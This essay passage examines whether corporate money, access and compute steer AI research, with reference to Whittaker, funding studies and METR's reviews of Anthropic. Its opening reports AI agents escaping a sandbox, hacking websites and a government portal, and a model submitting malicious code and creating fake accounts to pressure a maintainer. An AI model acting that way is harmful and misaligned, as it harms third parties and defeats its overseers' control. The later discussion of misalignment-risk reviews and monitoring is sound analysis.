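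Agents have also done serious things that nobody asked them to do. Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, one of which had breached an Australian government health portal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in a July test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

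These incidents are evidence for one step in the argument that Whittaker dismisses, namely that a capable system may pursue a task in ways its makers never intended. They don't show that AI will wipe out humanity, and nobody has a tested way of calculating the odds, but "no scientific basis" was too strong by October 2026.

A defender of Whittaker could fairly reply that people made reckless choices in these cases too. The British test, for instance, ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Someone who fears runaway agents and someone who fears irresponsible companies could both object to that experiment, but they would still disagree about whether more careful companies could keep control of much more capable systems.

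Whittaker's argument about capture doesn't depend on who is right about how powerful AI is. If AI were weak and oversold, the public would mainly lose some money and suffer some bad decisions because of captured researchers. But the public has far more reason to want investigators who don't need the companies' goodwill if AI can break into computers on its own initiative. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 19 cases mostly from OpenAI, and can't tell how many others it chose not to publish.

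Some of Whittaker's allies separate the question of whether AI companies can be trusted from the question of whether their technology is dangerous. After the heads of leading AI companies called for a pause in development in September 2026, Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) argued that the companies were untrustworthy and that their technology was dangerous. The digital rights group wanted strict regulation that was based on advice from independent experts and affected communities and did not entrench the largest companies.

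Gebru is more suspicious of the companies' warnings. In an interview reported in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), she called their position "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning capture of the industry's regulators, and wanted the companies held liable under existing laws. A law that requires very expensive safety tests, for example, might help a company that can afford them and ruin a smaller rival. But a company can benefit from a true warning, so its motive doesn't show whether the danger is real.

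Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk may disagree with Whittaker about what AI might do, but they make a version of her argument about who should investigate it. In their 2025 paper "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned against waiting for strong evidence of harm before regulating AI. They argued that companies greatly influence which evidence researchers produce, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

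### Public and philanthropic money

If company money is the problem, governments and foundations could fund the research instead. The most ambitious American attempt is the National AI Research Resource, meant to give university researchers the compute and data they can't afford. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, and in 2025 it invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

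In 2021 AI Now and Data & Society objected that a resource of this kind would probably rent its computers from the big cloud companies. Public money would then strengthen the firms researchers wanted independence from, and more people would do AI research that needs enormous amounts of compute. The pilot partly confirmed this. Its partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Microsoft alone pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud service. But the pilot also used supercomputers at universities and national laboratories, where technology companies can't cut off a critic's access.

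Even compute rented from a company like Microsoft could weaken capture if a public agency decided who received it. A researcher who gets computing time from the NSF has less reason to avoid annoying Microsoft, although the company still profits. AI Now's objection is therefore stronger as an argument about market power than about academic freedom.

Plenty of research on AI's harms needs little compute. Phan and her fellow editors explained that their questions required mostly time, not expensive hardware or large datasets, and they started their project with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars. Foundation money can also support a group of critics, as it does at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. The institute couldn't train a model to rival the largest companies' systems, but studying how those systems affect workers or refugees doesn't require one.

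Researchers funded by foundations can still come under pressure from their university. By Whittaker's account, New York University's engineering school warned AI Now to align its views with those of other engineering centres, and told it in early 2021 to find another home. Later that year, she said, the university took all of the institute's gift money, more than $4 million. She believes AI Now had become an obstacle to a school that wanted company-sponsored laboratories, though the university could have had other reasons for parting with it. She compared a $250,000 grant from the Ford Foundation, enough for a couple of researchers, with the $15 million that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had given Yale for an AI centre.

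Whittaker also criticized foundations for making researchers compete for small, short grants and promise a list of results, which leaves little time for slow, critical work. Researchers then chase fashionable subjects, and she thought many had joined the rush into AI for this reason. Phan and her colleagues had noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable" and admitted that this attracted them too.

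Foundations and rich donors can also shift the direction of a field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money paid to train people who then found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Donors could influence research without telling researchers what to conclude, because a student who cared about catastrophic risk could find a fellowship and a job more easily than one who cared about warehouse workers. People who consider catastrophic risk the most important problem will see this as philanthropy working well, but it is the same kind of influence that Whittaker attributes to companies.

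Governments also steer research, as the military did during the Cold War. In Australia, according to Phan and her colleagues, the main public grants favour research with commercial value, and politicians can interfere with projects that have won funding. A scholar who replaces Google's money with such a grant may still avoid awkward questions.

Funders differ in which questions they find awkward. Google has an interest in what people conclude about Google. The Ford Foundation doesn't sell a search engine, so it can fund a study of one without risking its income, and a government can do the same unless it is a customer of the company. A critic with several unrelated funders is safer still, because the laboratory could stay open if any one of them left.

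## Evidence on whether corporate money, access and compute steer research

Researchers have tried to measure the influence Whittaker describes. The number of researchers with ties to technology companies is the easiest part to measure, but estimates range from a tenth of papers to nearly every professor in a sample, mainly because the studies count different things.

### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, and then for company-funded graduate study or past company jobs, including internships. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. The percentages below leave out professors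 whose ties they couldn't determine.

| Professors | Direct company funding | Direct funding unknown | Any financial link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 118 | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 52 | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 16 | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Ethicists took company money more often than computer scientists in general, as Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise, but AI professors as a whole took it just as often. Companies seem to have funded AI research broadly, without singling out people who write about its ethics. On the wider measure the ethicists' figure is higher, at 97% against 88%, but in a group of 33 the difference is about three people. The AI total is also doubtful, because the figures for the four universities add up to 61, not 75.

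The true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 unclassified ethicists ever had a company grant, to 71%, if all of them did. The count also covers whole careers, so a small award from ten years ago counts the same as the grant that pays for a laboratory today. A count of grants can't establish Abdalla and Abdalla's claim that funding lets companies "decide what will and won't be researched".

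Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower figure for company funding. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. Abdalla and Abdalla would count a professor who won a Google award in 2016 as company-funded, but Gnewuch and Ruas wouldn't count that professor's 2021 paper if it thanked only the National Science Foundation.

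Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that acknowledgements also omit many industry ties in a neighbouring field. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and checked the 1,210 authors for disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie was disclosable if it involved funding, collaboration or employment recent enough that the journal required authors to declare it, which meant within three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

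The researchers found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any link to the industry. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The 49% figure is probably too low, because when the researchers compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

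A paper counted as having a company tie if even one of its authors had one, and the most common tie was past collaboration, such as writing a paper with a company employee. The count therefore doesn't show that companies paid for half of this research. Only 21% of the authors had any disclosable tie. The most connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

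Journals tend to ask those authors to judge other people's work. About a third of the papers that had an academic editor went to one with a disclosable tie. Counting editors and reviewers as well as authors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the papers had some link to the industry. That figure is less reliable because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named. The researchers had links of their own to declare. Their research centre has taken money from Microsoft, and two of them attended a workshop where Google paid for participants' accommodation.

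### The selection effect

A company can change what a field produces without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers study why people share false stories online and another 50 study how a platform's design spreads them. All of them are honest, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds the first group, who hire assistants and publish three papers a year each. Their topic's share of the field's papers rises from 50% (50 of 100) to 75% (150 of 200).

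This is the selection effect, a shift in a field's output that comes from whom funders support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call it "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. The advantage can grow over time, because researchers who publish more get better jobs and more influence over what others study. All 100 researchers could truthfully say that no sponsor had ever pressed them to change a result. Declaring every grant would help readers notice the problem, but it wouldn't restore the balance.

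Research that a company favours can also be true and useful. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity, which is real, but this research draws attention away from sugar. A technology company has a similar reason to prefer studies of its users' mistakes to studies of its product's design.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 295 papers, which they sorted into five topics by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. If industry ties were spread evenly across topics, about half of the papers in each would have them. Mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis were close to that. Ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments with false headlines, and uncommon in research on the dynamics of the platforms. The misinformation group had nearly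 twice as many papers as the platform group but received about half as many citations per paper.

This pattern is what we would expect if companies steered research towards users, but the study can't establish that they did. As its authors acknowledge, companies may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or supported people who already had suitable interests. Researchers may also have become prominent first and attracted companies later. A company criticised for spreading false stories might fund misinformation research to reduce the problem. The mental health result is hard to reconcile with a simple account of companies avoiding embarrassing subjects, because Instagram's effect on teenagers is among the most embarrassing for Meta. However, the study compared topics, not conclusions, so it can't show whether researchers with ties were gentler on Meta than the others.

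### What AI companies publish

For AI, the closest comparison is between companies' papers and those of universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models and adjusting their behaviour before release, and left research on bias largely to the universities.

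Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for terms related to risks after release, including medical use, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Commercial incentives may explain why companies neglect these subjects, but something else must explain much of the universities' neglect, perhaps that outsiders can't get the data. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% against 12%.

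After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers altogether. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, the universities published 28 and the companies 24, so the subject made up about twice as large a share of the companies' work as of the universities'. Customers notice when a chatbot gets facts wrong and may stop paying for it, but when someone uses a chatbot to write propaganda, the harm falls mostly on other people.

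The search misses papers that use different words, and it can't count research that companies keep to themselves. Besides money, Strauss and colleagues blame a philosophy concerned with existential risk. They think it led companies, and later some universities, to study dangers within the model rather than its everyday use. A researcher with no company funding could hold the same ideas.

Gnewuch and Ruas found only small differences when they compared papers by funder. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields those papers cited most, against 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. Their title says that company-funded work is more insular, but their results support this only weakly. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more than expected, but this tendency was stronger among papers with other funding and among those with none. The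 fields are also so broad, with linguistics counted as one, that the comparison could miss a shift from studying who controls AI to studying how to debias it.

The difference in citations is clearer. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Company money may therefore have more influence on which research gets noticed than its 10% share suggests. But companies may also choose researchers who were already successful, and company-funded papers often introduce software that thousands of others use and cite.

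The selection effect could work in AI ethics as it could in social media research, since some of the same companies fund both fields and control much of the data. But the percentages don't carry over, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied a few famous journals and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also doubt whether their results extend to less prominent publications. In addition, AI researchers can experiment on open-weight models, whereas nobody outside Meta can run a copy of Facebook's feed.

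### Does compute create the dependence?

Evidence from the decade before Whittaker's essay supports her premise that universities can't match the companies' compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models, focusing on the quarter that used the most compute for their time. University laboratories built about 65% of those in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, universities built only one without outside help.

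Many academics turned to models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of papers that used or studied Google's BERT or related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

Statements from inside the industry challenge the premise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in AI's abilities. Algorithms here are training methods, and better ones produce a more capable model from the same chips. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, less than outsiders had assumed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

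Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking efficient. But McCandlish said that the company has proposed regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ calculations upward, a tenth of the earlier threshold, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most competitors. Independent researchers agree that algorithms matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if chip prices stayed the same, a model that costs $36 million to train today would cost about $1 million in two years.

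A university could then afford today's best model, but by then the companies would have better ones. "Fewer than 10²⁶" can also still be an enormous number. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶, so a laboratory would need about 8,000 chips to finish within a year. Better algorithms may even favour whoever has the most chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

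If algorithms are the main source of progress, researchers may depend on companies for knowledge as well as chips, because a public agency can grant a university computing time but not the training methods that companies keep secret.

New companies have nevertheless entered the field since 2021. Whittaker had the American giants in mind, but the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies haven't released.

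A researcher who can wait three months can therefore study a system close to the best public one. But most of the new models also come from companies, and their makers disclose only part of how they built them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A scholar can test such a model for bias but may be unable to trace the bias to its source. Exceptions include a model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code.

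Whittaker's claim about compute holds for researchers who want to build the most capable models, but much less for those who want to examine them. Gender Shades, for example, needed very little computing. Someone studying whether a chatbot worsens its users' delusions needs conversations, complaints and the company's internal tests. Strauss and colleagues point out that the companies hold nearly all of that material, so more chips wouldn't help.

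### A reviewer who needed the company's permission

METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, depended on Anthropic for access but took no payment for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 tests, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic also let METR use the model for ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

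In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or stopped publication.

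The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

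A reviewer who depends on a company can evidently still criticise it, and METR learned things that a fully independent critic couldn't have known. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, yet Anthropic later gave METR more access.

One case can't establish how companies usually behave, especially since the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked. METR was also checking Anthropic's answer to a question Anthropic had chosen itself. Whittaker would want someone to ask whether a private company should be making such decisions at all, and access to a risk report doesn't help much in answering that question.

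Greater access brought tighter limits on what METR could publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it wrote in a companion review that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other AI developers. That reason is believable, since competitors would probably want the information, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.
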